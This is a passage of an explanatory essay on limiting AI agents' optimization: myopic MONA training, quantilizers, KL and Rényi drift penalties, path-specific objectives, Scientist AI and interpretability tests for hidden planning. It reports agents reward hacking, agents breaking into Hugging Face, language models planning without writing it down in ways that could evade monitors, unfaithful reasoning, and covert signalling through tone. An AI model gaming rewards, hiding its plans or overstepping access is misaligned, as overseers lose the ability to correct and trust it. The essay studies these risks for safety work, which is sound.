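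A short horizon makes some long tasks harder. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) studies "myopic traps", where an action looks like one of the best next steps but makes the goal much harder or impossible to reach. If a task has 200 steps and each carries a 1 percent chance of a wrong turn that the agent can't undo, the agent finishes 13 percent of the time. With a 0.1 percent chance at each step, it finishes 82 percent of the time. A short-sighted agent relies on its overseer to recognize the traps, and an overseer who misses one will approve the action that leads into it.

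Recoverable mistakes do much less harm. In the comments on the forum post about MONA, one commenter worried that an agent using a computer would learn actions that look good to its judges but accomplish nothing. A reply considered an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve of clicking on the menu, but would then approve of going back and clicking on the booking page, so the agent would waste some steps and still book the table. The reply also suggested letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action, and grouping about a hundred clicks into a single step.

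Current training methods have moved partway towards this. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, reports that developers increasingly reward individual steps instead of only the final result. But rewarding steps doesn't by itself shorten the planning horizon. The ordinary RL agents in the MONA experiments received a reward at each step, and they cheated because later rewards still influenced earlier choices. If developers calculate each step's reward from the final result, they bring back the long horizon MONA is meant to remove.

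How much performance an agent loses by having a short horizon depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with perfect approval would do as well as the best possible agent. If the approval instead reflects how well an expert would finish the task from each point, the agent does at least as well as the expert, but it loses the strategies that only it could have foreseen. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably have rejected the move, so an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it.

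Giving up such moves in Go would not have improved safety, because the rules define winning exactly. That sacrifice makes more sense for an agent whose designers can't fully specify what they want and can't tell a brilliant plan from a harmful one. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 because those systems were too weak and worked where little was at stake, but the following year OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

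## Limits on search and on goals

A short horizon doesn't limit how hard an agent searches within a single step, so some agents in the MONA programming test still cheated. In 2015, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting the search itself. Her agent, the quantilizer, picks at random among good actions instead of taking the best one it can find. Other researchers instead try to remove the agent's reasons for steering certain things, or to build a system with no goals of its own.

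### How a quantilizer works

The designers start from a base distribution, such as the actions a competent person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. The quantilizer ranks these actions by their expected value for its goal, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random. If q is 1, it imitates the person. As q shrinks towards zero, the quantilizer comes closer to always taking the best action the person could take.

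MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, gives the example of an AI that has to cure cancer. An unrestricted optimizer might lower cancer rates by increasing the rate of some other fatal illness. People rarely fight cancer that way, so the plan has a tiny probability in the base distribution, and the quantilizer is unlikely to choose it even if the plan scores highest under its flawed goal.

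The guarantee follows from a short calculation. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total base probability of q, so it divides each of their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. It gives every other action a probability of zero. For every action, then,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

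The probability of an outcome y is the sum, over all actions, of the chance of taking the action times the chance that it leads to y. Therefore

P_Q(y) = Σ Q(a)·P(y|a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)·P(y|a) = P_D(y)/q

A quantilizer makes no outcome more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. With q = 0.01, the factor is 100, or about 6.6 bits. If a storm has a base probability of 1/1,024 of hitting the region the agent prefers, the quantilizer can send it there at most 9.8 percent of the time, while an optimizer with the same foresight might succeed every time. The limit holds no matter how well the agent predicts or how small its actions are.

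The same calculation applies to harm. MIRI reports that a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected harm at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times. Designers don't have to specify the harms, as most impact penalties require in some form. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same cap on expected harm has a higher expected score.

One critic argues that a quantilizer is little more than an optimizer with a restricted output. Suppose somebody draws 100 actions at random from the base distribution, numbers them, and lets a perfect optimizer do nothing but name a number. The optimizer has about 6.6 bits of choice, as the quantilizer does, and its pick will be roughly as good. MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs, and were generally not satisfied with that approach, so the critic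 considers quantilizers a failure too. But restricting output alone doesn't control what the options are, and here every option is something the trusted source might have done.

The numbered list also suggests a way to approximate a quantilizer: draw N actions and take the best. An action can be chosen only if it is drawn, so its probability of being chosen is at most N times its base probability. The method takes a lot of computation when the agent has to find very rare actions, since finding the best one in a billion takes about a billion draws. *Quantilization*, a forum reference page, calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a practical design, and a reply in the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, calls training one an open problem.

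### Outcomes that are already common

With q = 0.01, the guarantee does not limit the probability of an outcome whose base probability is 1 percent or more, because 100 times that is at least 100 percent. If a city has a 4 percent chance of a hurricane in a given year, a quantilizer with good enough forecasts could make that hurricane certain. In the harbour example, where the storm hits each harbour half the time, even q = 0.5 lets the agent choose which one is destroyed.

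Chaos makes this weakness worse. A person who runs the fans normally doesn't know how they affect the storm, yet about half of all ordinary schedules send it to the south harbour. A quantilizer that knows which schedules do this, and gains from it, can fill the top fraction it samples from with them, and each would look normal to an inspector.

MIRI's summary acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when the guarantee survives. He divides an agent's true performance into U, the score the designers wrote down, and I, everything they left out. He assumes that the human demonstrations are decent, meaning that I averages at least −k across them. If I can only be zero or negative, the quantilizer's true performance is at least

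E_Q[U] − k/q

For example, if k is 0.1 points, lowering q from 1 to 0.1 raises the possible hidden loss from 0.1 points to 1 point. Lowering q this way improves the guarantee only if the visible score rises by more than 0.9 points.

The guarantee no longer holds if the effects the designers left out can also be enormously good. The ordinary fan schedules that save the south harbour offset the ones that destroy it, so the average looks harmless even though the quantilizer may keep only the destructive half. Carey proves that when hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

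He also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. A car in a valley earns points for being far to the right, although the goal is to reach the finish quickly. A hopping robot earns points for leaning forward, although the goal is to travel forward. A pinball player can score points repeatedly by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three tasks, an agent trained to maximize the score exploited the flaw in it, and the quantilizers did better on the intended goal.

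The quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving and pinball. Pinball is the only one of these tasks covered by the theory's guarantee. The quantilizers may have done worse because they had too few examples to learn from. Carey trained them to copy the best-scoring demonstrations, and the best 1 percent of his 380 pinball games is only about four games.

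### Ten choices, or a million

The limit of 6.6 bits applies to one decision. Over ten independent decisions with q = 0.01, an agent can make a particular sequence of actions 100¹⁰ times as likely, which is 66 bits. Suppose a disaster requires ten specific actions in a row, and the trusted source takes each one 1 percent of the time. The source would produce that sequence once in 10²⁰ attempts, while a quantilizer that ranks each of those actions first would produce it every time.

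Quantilizing each choice separately can limit an agent only mildly. The ventilation agent chooses twenty times a day whether to start a fan now or one second later. With q = 0.5 for each choice, it always takes the option it prefers, so it gets its favourite of the 1,048,576 possible schedules. If it instead quantilizes the whole day's schedule with q = 0.01, its chance of getting that favourite is at most about 1 in 10,000.

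A thought experiment about a stock-trading AI shows why it is risky to assume that the harms of separate decisions add up. Each minute, the AI buys or sells one share, and the base distribution is a coin toss. Unknown to its designers, another computer records each sale as a 1 and each purchase as a 0, then runs the file as a program after a million minutes. No single trade is more than twice as likely as under the coin toss, but the right sequence of trades would write and launch a dangerous AI. An agent that cared only about each minute's profit wouldn't do this, but the limit on each trade wouldn't stop an agent that had a reason to.

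Applying the limit to the whole plan closes this gap but makes the agent much less useful. If an agent has to make 200 decisions with 6.6 bits of optimization in total, it could spread them evenly by setting q to about 0.977 for each decision. It would then reject only the worst 2.3 percent of the actions its model predicts a human might take, so its work would be little better than imitation.

A later version handles sequences of decisions by limiting how much more often the agent reaches any state of the world than the trusted source would. A computer can efficiently find the best policy within this limit when the world is small enough to list every state. For the stock trader, the states would have to include the contents of the file, which the designers didn't know existed.

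Delegation raises a similar problem. An agent that only has to do "well enough" might build an unrestricted optimizer to do the job. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer would avoid this as long as such delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution. That was a reasonable assumption in 2015, but if even 1 percent of competent workers would now hand the task to a powerful AI agent, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could do so every time.

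### Penalties on drift in language models

Developers of language models already use a relative of the quantilizer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. To keep the language model close to its original behaviour, they subtract a penalty for drift:

E[U] − β·KL(π‖π₀)

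U is the reward, π and π₀ are the output distributions of the trained and original models, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π₀) over the trained model's outputs. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) shows that training with this penalty approximates a Bayesian update, with the original model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence.

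A quantilizer limits the largest ratio of new to old probability, while a KL limit restricts the average logarithm of that ratio. The table shows how much this difference matters when both limits are 6.6 bits.

| Base probability of an outcome | Highest probability with q = 0.01 | Highest probability with a KL limit of 6.6 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,024 | 9.8% | 75% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 38% |

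An agent under the KL limit can behave normally most of the time and spend the whole allowance on one rare outcome.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes an extreme version of this problem. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential, which makes them much more common than in a bell curve. The paper proves that if the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL penalty. If errors in the reward model cause the extreme rewards, these policies may be no more useful than the original model.

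Suppose an ordinary output has a 1/t³ chance of scoring above t, which gives an average score of 1.5. A policy copies the original model, except that it raises the chance of scoring above t to 10/t. Its average score exceeds 16 for every threshold in the table.

| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding it, before and after | KL | Order-2 Rényi divergence | Logarithm of the largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
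| 100 | 1 in a million → 1 in 10 | 1.5 bits | 13 bits | 17 bits |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion → 1 in 1,000 | 0.03 bits | 20 bits | 30 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ → 1 in 100,000 | 0.0004 bits | 27 bits | 43 bits |

As the cheating becomes rarer and more extreme, KL falls towards zero while the other two measures rise. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could not use any of these policies, because each one exceeds its 6.6-bit limit on the largest ratio.

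Rényi divergence is a family of measures with an adjustable order α:

D_α = (1/(α − 1)) · log Σ π^α · π₀^(1−α)

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL as α approaches 1, and it approaches the logarithm of the largest probability ratio as α goes to infinity. A quantilizer caps that ratio, so it in effect limits the divergence of infinite order. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that a limit on Rényi divergence keeps the average reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, though that class excludes tails as heavy as 1/t³. In their experiments, which included deliberate attacks on the reward model, higher-order penalties reduced inflated scores and kept the learned reward closer to the reference reward than a KL penalty did.

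A cap on probabilities limits the harm from a bad reward but doesn't make the reward useful. Kwa and colleagues also studied an agent that picks at random among all outputs above a reward threshold, much as a quantilizer does. When the reward's errors are independent of quality and have heavy enough tails, raising the threshold eventually selects for errors alone, and the average quality falls back to that of the original model.

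How soon this will matter in practice is uncertain. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models on tens of thousands of texts and found that the rewards mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 19 bits and gain only about 0.02 points of reward. They proved that a KL penalty can work well when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, but they doubt that real errors are independent.

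Developers still widely use the KL penalty, according to *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), which proposes limiting drift in the reward model's internal representation instead. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the KL penalty works "decently well" but that penalizing steepness in the training objective usually works better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists designing objectives that are robust to a wrong reward among the field's most important open problems.

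All these measures of drift also depend on the reference model. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a KL limit stops being reliable for an advanced agent when the reference is a model that predicts what a trusted person would do. A good predictor stays uncertain in situations it has never seen. Suppose a trusted person would never press a certain button, but the predictor gives it a 1 percent chance because it has no records of anyone near such a button. Pressing it would then count as only 6.6 bits of drift from the predictor, even though the drift from the person's real behaviour would be infinite. A quantilizer with the same predictor as its base distribution would have the same weakness. Current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly, but Cohen and colleagues found signs of it in a language model they trained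 further.

### Removing the motive to steer one thing

It is difficult to hide the fans' effect on the weather from an agent that understands how air behaves. A limit on goals avoids this problem because the agent gains nothing by using the effect, even if it knows about it.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes this with a causal diagram, where an arrow from one thing to another means the first influences the second. For the data centre, one chain of arrows runs from the fan schedule to the building's temperature and then to the agent's score, since a cool building earns a higher score. Another chain runs from the fan schedule to the storm and then to the score, because a nearby storm brings cool air and saves electricity. In general, an agent may have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows runs from its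 action, through that thing, to its score.

Their method trains the agent as if somebody had erased the arrow from the fans to the storm. It scores each action a by

U(a, Z(ā))

where Z is the storm's path and Z(ā) is the path it would have taken after a default action, ā. Suppose schedule A saves 100 dollars directly, while schedule B saves 99 dollars directly and another 20 by drawing the storm closer. An ordinary agent prefers B, with 119 dollars. An agent trained with this objective compares 100 with 99 and chooses A.

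If B saved 101 dollars directly, the agent would choose it, and the storm would come closer anyway. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their agent may still systematically affect the protected variable as a side effect. Their method is therefore safe only if that variable is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box that opens easily for someone who knows where to press, but stays shut if people fumble with it or use it as a mallet.

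A skilled forecaster might be able to steer a storm with a puff of air, but an unaimed puff is as likely to save a harbour as to destroy it. Coolant draining into the harbour is different because it poisons the water whether or not anybody wants it to. There is no motive to remove in that case, so the agent needs an impact penalty or a rule against draining.

Path-specific objectives also avoid a problem that impact penalties can cause. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), an agent receives a bonus for keeping possible future tasks achievable. If a person is eating, any future task involving the food is about to become impossible, so the agent has a reason to take the food away. Krakovna and colleagues fix this by ignoring tasks that would have become impossible anyway. An agent with a path-specific objective has no reason to change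 the protected variable or to keep it from changing.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects this idea to intention. It proves that, under its own formal definition of intention, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a causal path leads from its decision through that outcome to something it values. Removing that path therefore stops the agent from steering towards the outcome.

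Designers still have to list the variables they want to protect, just as they would have to list the vases. They also need a trustworthy causal model. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't show how much of an action's effect travels along each path when the effect takes more than a single time step.

### A predictor without goals

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a broader limit called Scientist AI, a system meant to explain the world from observations instead of acting in it. It has two parts. A world model generates theories that could account for the data, and a second part answers questions by weighing those theories, giving its answers as probabilities to avoid overconfidence. Researchers could use the system to develop and test hypotheses, or as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the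 risk is too high.

Such a system keeps the foresight needed for steering but is supposed to have no preference among the futures it predicts. However, if it is rewarded when its forecasts come true, it could benefit from forecasts that make themselves true, such as a warning that starts a run on a bank. The causal diagram would then contain a path from its answer through the bank to its score. That path doesn't exist if the system learns only from records made before it gives an answer.

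Even a predictor with no goals can become part of a system that steers outcomes. Suppose a user, or a few lines of code, asks it for the probability that the storm will hit the south harbour under each of the 1,048,576 fan schedules, then runs the schedule with the highest probability. The resulting system has up to 20 bits of choice, and its goal comes from the user or the code.

Used as a guardrail, the predictor could reduce steering by other agents. If the storm had a 50 percent chance of hitting each harbour by default, the guardrail could reject any schedule that moved those odds far from even. An impact penalty compares forecasts in the same way, but here the predictor makes the comparison independently of the agent that gains from the action. The guardrail would still need to count the combined effects of many small actions, or the agent could move the odds a little at a time.

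### Whether a system that wants nothing is safe

*Poorly-Aimed Death Rays*, an essay on an AI safety forum, argues that removing an AI's desires misses the main danger. In its central analogy, an engineer's employer wants to destroy Jupiter with a beam fired up a tunnel from inside the Earth. Crystals with no desires produce the beam, and the engineer can predict its direction with 97 percent confidence. At full power, the remaining error is enough for the beam to graze the tunnel wall and destroy the Earth. Shielding fails. A switch meant to cut the power also fails, because the beam kills the engineer before news of the error arrives. At low power, the beam is safe but leaves Jupiter intact. The essay concludes that sufficiently strong optimization is deadly unless somebody aims it perfectly from the start. It admits that the analogy proves nothing by itself.

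The argument also holds without the crystals, because search alone can make a disaster likely. Suppose a planner with no goals of its own lists possible ways to cut a data centre's electricity bill and prints the cheapest. One plan in 10,000 is disastrous, and the disastrous plans are the cheapest because the score leaves out whatever they destroy. If the planner compares 10 random plans, it prints a disastrous one 0.1 percent of the time. With 1,000 plans the figure is about 9.5 percent, and with 100,000 it is more than 99.9 percent.

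A commenter replied to the essay that an AI without volition would still be "incomparably safer", because people could move slowly, stop at set points and examine its modelled outputs first. Someone else answered that an AI has volition in the relevant sense as soon as it receives a command, since it then optimizes some output that affects the world. Another pointed out that at least 97 percent of deaths worldwide happen without anybody's volition. That figure is good evidence that harm doesn't require intent, but it doesn't show whether the same powerful machine would be safer without goals.

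Defenders of goal limits can point out that a printed plan, unlike the beam, does nothing until somebody carries it out. People can check it first, or ask a separate predictor what it would lead to. A planner without goals also has no reason to disguise a flaw, disable the check or try again after a refusal. This reply is strong when people can recognize a bad plan, but weak when the harm is hard to see, as with an ordinary-looking fan schedule, or when people are in such a hurry that they run every plan automatically.

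They can also reduce the power of the search. In the electricity example, comparing 10 plans makes a disaster at most 10 times as likely as choosing one plan at random, which is the same guarantee a quantilizer gives. The essay objects that a weaker search also limits what the agent can achieve, just as a weak beam can't destroy Jupiter. Some valuable tasks may indeed need more optimization than any safe limit allows, but a limited search may be enough for smaller tasks, such as cutting an electricity bill a little better than a competent person would.

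Of these proposals, only caps on probability limit steering itself. A quantilizer that covers the whole plan restricts every outcome that is rare enough under the base distribution, including ones nobody thought to list. A high-order Rényi limit does something similar, but less strictly. A KL penalty limits steering on average but leaves room for rare, extreme acts. A path-specific objective leaves the agent's ability to steer intact but directs it away from chosen variables. Scientist AI lets whoever asks the questions choose the target.

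Changing what an agent steers toward can still help where a cap on its optimization is weakest. A quantilizer could make a hurricane certain if the base chance is 4 percent, but designers can list the storm as a protected variable, which removes the agent's motive to influence it. Neither limit covers outcomes that are fairly common, useful to the agent and missing from the designers' list.

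## Detecting planning in trained systems

A limit on planning helps only if designers can tell whether an agent keeps to it, and an agent's planning is much harder to check than the size of its actions. Even an agent trained one step at a time may learn to plan ahead.

In a 2019 discussion of how impact measures handle chaotic weather, Filan said he was probably most excited about transparency tools, which let researchers examine the inside of a system. He hoped they could show when a system is deliberately optimizing for a part of the world that people don't want it to care about, such as the people who will live in the far future. He thought a major drawback was that this might require philosophical advances on what a mind's internal states refer to, and a better understanding of what optimization is.

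Both difficulties arise with the data-centre agent. Suppose an inspector finds an internal signal that rises whenever a storm heads for the south harbour. The signal might stand for the storm, for falling air pressure or for cheap cooling, which usually occur together. The inspector would have to separate them, perhaps by feeding the agent readings that show a storm without a drop in temperature. Even if the signal stands for the storm, the agent has a legitimate use for it, because a weather forecast helps it cool the building. The inspector would still have to find out whether the agent chooses fan schedules to move the storm or only to prepare for it.

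### Steering by habit

An agent can also steer without any planning that an inspector could find. The forum post *Draft* points out that biological evolution has no target written down anywhere, yet its results look nothing like those of ordinary random chemistry. The post defines optimization by where a system ends up, so it counts both a probe that rolls to the bottom of a crater and a rocket that carries samples back to Earth, although only the rocket needs sensors and a computer.

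Training can produce steering in a similar way. Suppose ordinary RL has reinforced the fan schedules that happen to bring cool storms. The finished agent could be a table that lists one schedule for each of 1,024 air-pressure patterns. A schedule of twenty two-way choices takes 20 bits, so the whole table fits in about 2.6 kilobytes. The agent predicts nothing and compares no options while it runs, but it could steer as well as a planner in familiar weather because the table stores the results of the search done during training.

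Psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed actions partly by changing how much the goal is worth. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) explains that habitual behaviour responds relatively little to such a change, while goal-directed behaviour depends on the expected outcome. If electricity became free, a planning agent that knew this would have no reason to attract storms, but the table would keep attracting them. A habit identified this way can still be unsafe, so designers who want to prevent steering have to examine what the training rewarded as well as how the finished agent makes decisions.

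### A planner that nobody built

Training can also create a planner in a system that started without one. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent had no built-in world model or search procedure and learned from 250 million steps of play.

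Bush and colleagues counted the agent as planning if it formed possible sequences of actions, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on the results. They began with linear probes, simple formulas for predicting a fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another did the same for the agent's own movements. The smallest probes had only 160 adjustable numbers, so they had little capacity to solve the puzzle themselves. They predicted the agent's future moves far better than probes given only the board.

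The decoded routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent appeared to replace routes that wouldn't work. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, its plans became more accurate during the wait, as they would if a search were still running.

The best evidence came from changing the plans. Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's activity to make it represent the long route. They counted an alteration as successful only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they made alterations of similar strength using random probes.

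| Network layer altered | Agent walked the long route | Same, random probes | Agent pushed a box along the long route | Same, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results with random probes varied widely, but the overall difference is hard to explain unless the agent was using the plans that the probes found. A trained system may therefore plan even if its design doesn't include a planner.

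Sokoban also made the inspection unusually easy. The network's activity had the same layout as the board, and the researchers could guess which facts a planner would need. Filan's problem of reference hardly arose, because the squares of the board were already clearly defined. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in another type of network, but leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

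### Choosing the rhyme before the line

Language models have no such map. They learn their own strategies during training, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes these strategies as "inscrutable" to the developers. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it could produce a rhyming poem by improvising each line up to its last word and only then looking for a rhyme.

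Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes prepares a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. They gave it a line about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Internal patterns linked to "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the line ended in "habit" instead, and the words leading up to it changed too. In 25 other poems, they inserted the pattern for a word they chose, and the model ended its line with that word 70 percent of the time.

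The change in the earlier words matters because a model can represent a future word without planning for it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) suggests that planning requires the early representation to influence all the words leading up to the planned one. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a similar standard and explain why a successful probe isn't enough. If a model counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, even though counting requires no plan.

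One test of planning used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an", the model has to anticipate the noun. Among five Qwen-3 models, the smallest two always wrote "a", and only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, wrote "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that required it. Suppressing the internal pattern for the planned noun made successful models worse at these cases, and strengthening it fivefold made unsuccessful ones much better. In rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early but seldom adapted the rest of the line to it.

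*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows how easily a probe can mislead an inspector. In the largest models of three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63 percent of the new lines switched to the other rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none did, because those models kept using the last word of the previous line. An inspector with only a probe would have wrongly concluded that Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, like Gemma-3-27B, used a plan stored at the line break.

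An inspector can just as easily miss a planning mechanism by checking each component separately. Ma and Rui found no measurable effect when they altered, one at a time, Gemma's attention heads, the components that move information between words. Altering five together switched the rhyme in 46 percent of lines, and a more precise version of the test switched it in 57 percent.

Rhyming requires a plan of only a few words, and longer plans are harder to find. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through a grid towards a goal. Their best decoders used the model's internal activity to predict its next move 66 percent of the time and all of its next five moves 7 percent of the time. Random guessing would get five moves right 0.1 percent of the time, but this is a weak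 comparison because routes often contain straight stretches, which make several moves in a row easy to guess. Altering a single layer of the network at the places where they had read the plans didn't change the model's actions, so Arghal and colleagues leave the causal link open.

### Plans the model doesn't write down

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and inspectors can read this much more easily than internal activity. If the ventilation agent wrote that it was delaying a fan to bring a storm closer, a person or another model could stop the agent.

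The rhyme experiments show that a model can plan without writing the plan down. Hanna and Ameisen warn that such planning could let a model scheme without alerting monitors. A model's written explanation of how it reached an answer can also be wrong. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one. Inside the model, one pathway had estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. The model gave this explanation after answering, so the example is better evidence about its self-knowledge than about reasoning it writes before answering.

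Reasoning that a model writes before answering can also be misleading. *What's the plan?* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers biased models towards wrong answers, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified those answers. The models must already have been considering the answers when they began to explain. The paper also reports that researchers could change both rhymes and answers to questions by altering the internal activity of many models. Text can also carry information that a monitor doesn't notice, as when the loan agent conveyed nationality through its tone.

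Written reasoning is most useful to a monitor when the agent can't do the task without it. The unwritten plans found so far in language models cover a line of verse or a few moves on a grid. A plan to steer a storm over several weeks might be too long for a model to work out without writing, which is some reason to keep monitoring the text. But Hanna and Ameisen found that unwritten planning improves with model size, and the largest model whose internal mechanisms they traced had 14 billion parameters, so their results don't show how far ahead a much larger model could plan without writing. An agent that steers by habit would also have no plan to write down.

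### Inferring goals from behaviour

Inspectors who can't look inside an agent can ask how well a suspected goal predicts its actions. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, base a formal measure on this idea, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). For a known goal U, it is

MEG = max E[ Σ ( log₂ π_U(d|s) − log₂(1/k) ) ]

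Here d is the agent's decision, s is what it observed beforehand, and k is the number of options it had. π_U(d|s) is the probability that a model of a U-seeking agent assigns to the decision. The model assumes a given level of success at achieving U and otherwise makes the agent's behaviour as random as possible. The maximum is over all possible levels of success, and E averages over the agent's actual behaviour. MEG therefore measures how much better the goal predicts the agent's decisions than chance does.

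In their main example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80 percent of the time. The best goal-based model predicts exactly that, and its average log-probability is

0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = −0.72

Chance gives −1, so the mouse scores 0.28 bits. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which make the score 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

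The score can't exceed the number of bits an agent can steer through its choices, so the ventilation agent could score up to 20 bits a day. But to calculate its score, the inspector must know which schedules send the storm to which harbour. MacDermott and colleagues say their method requires running different policies in the environment, not just watching the agent. In chaotic weather, an inspector who knows less than the agent might see only a seemingly random series of fan starts.

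The inspector could count storms instead, but that would be slow. Suppose the agent raises the south harbour's share of storms from 50 to 60 percent. Using a standard one-sided test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the inspector would need about 150 storms to have an 80 percent chance of noticing.

One of MacDermott and colleagues' theorems seems to allow faster detection of long-term plans. Suppose everything that connects an agent's decisions to a later outcome passes through some earlier state. The agent must then appear at least as goal-directed towards the earlier state as towards the outcome. An agent trying to control next week's outcome must therefore appear goal-directed towards tomorrow's state, so the inspector doesn't have to wait a week.

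Chaos makes the theorem hard to use. Tiny movements of air, which ordinary weather stations would miss, carry part of the agent's influence on tomorrow's weather. But measuring them all would practically record the fan schedule itself. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any agent whose behaviour isn't random can get the maximum score for its own actions if the inspector allows for any possible goal. With a record that detailed, even an innocent agent following fixed rules could look as though it were steering the air.

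### Tests of effort

Everitt and colleagues measure how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal that somebody gives it. Their score is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one test, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement had random error. Suppose random choices would give an average height of 15 centimetres, and a model that measured as carefully as it could would reach 17. If it reached 16, it would score 0.5. Everitt and colleagues estimated what each model could do by first testing it on the separate parts of the task, such as measuring a single block.

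Most of the eight models tested, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, were not fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. The models' ranking was fairly consistent across four kinds of task, which suggests that the goal-directedness score reflects something general about each model. Telling a model to "really go for it" raised its score somewhat. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems.

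A low score doesn't show that an agent lacks other goals. Everitt and colleagues tested only the goal in the prompt, and they acknowledge that training may have given the models competing aims, such as finishing quickly. An agent that devoted its effort to moving storms might score low on a block-stacking task.

Arghal and colleagues found a harmless example of an unrequested target. They put a key in a grid with no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. They suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Since it reached the real goal in 98.9 percent of runs, a test that checked only for success would hardly have revealed this behavior.

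*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from a system's internal states. MEG's dependence on the variables the inspector chooses supports this criticism. But a safety inspector may only need to answer a narrower question, such as whether the agent changes its fan schedules when the same change would move a storm towards the south harbour. That question has a definite answer even if "goal" has no definite meaning, although chaos may make the answer impossible to find.

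### Could a test certify that an agent doesn't plan?

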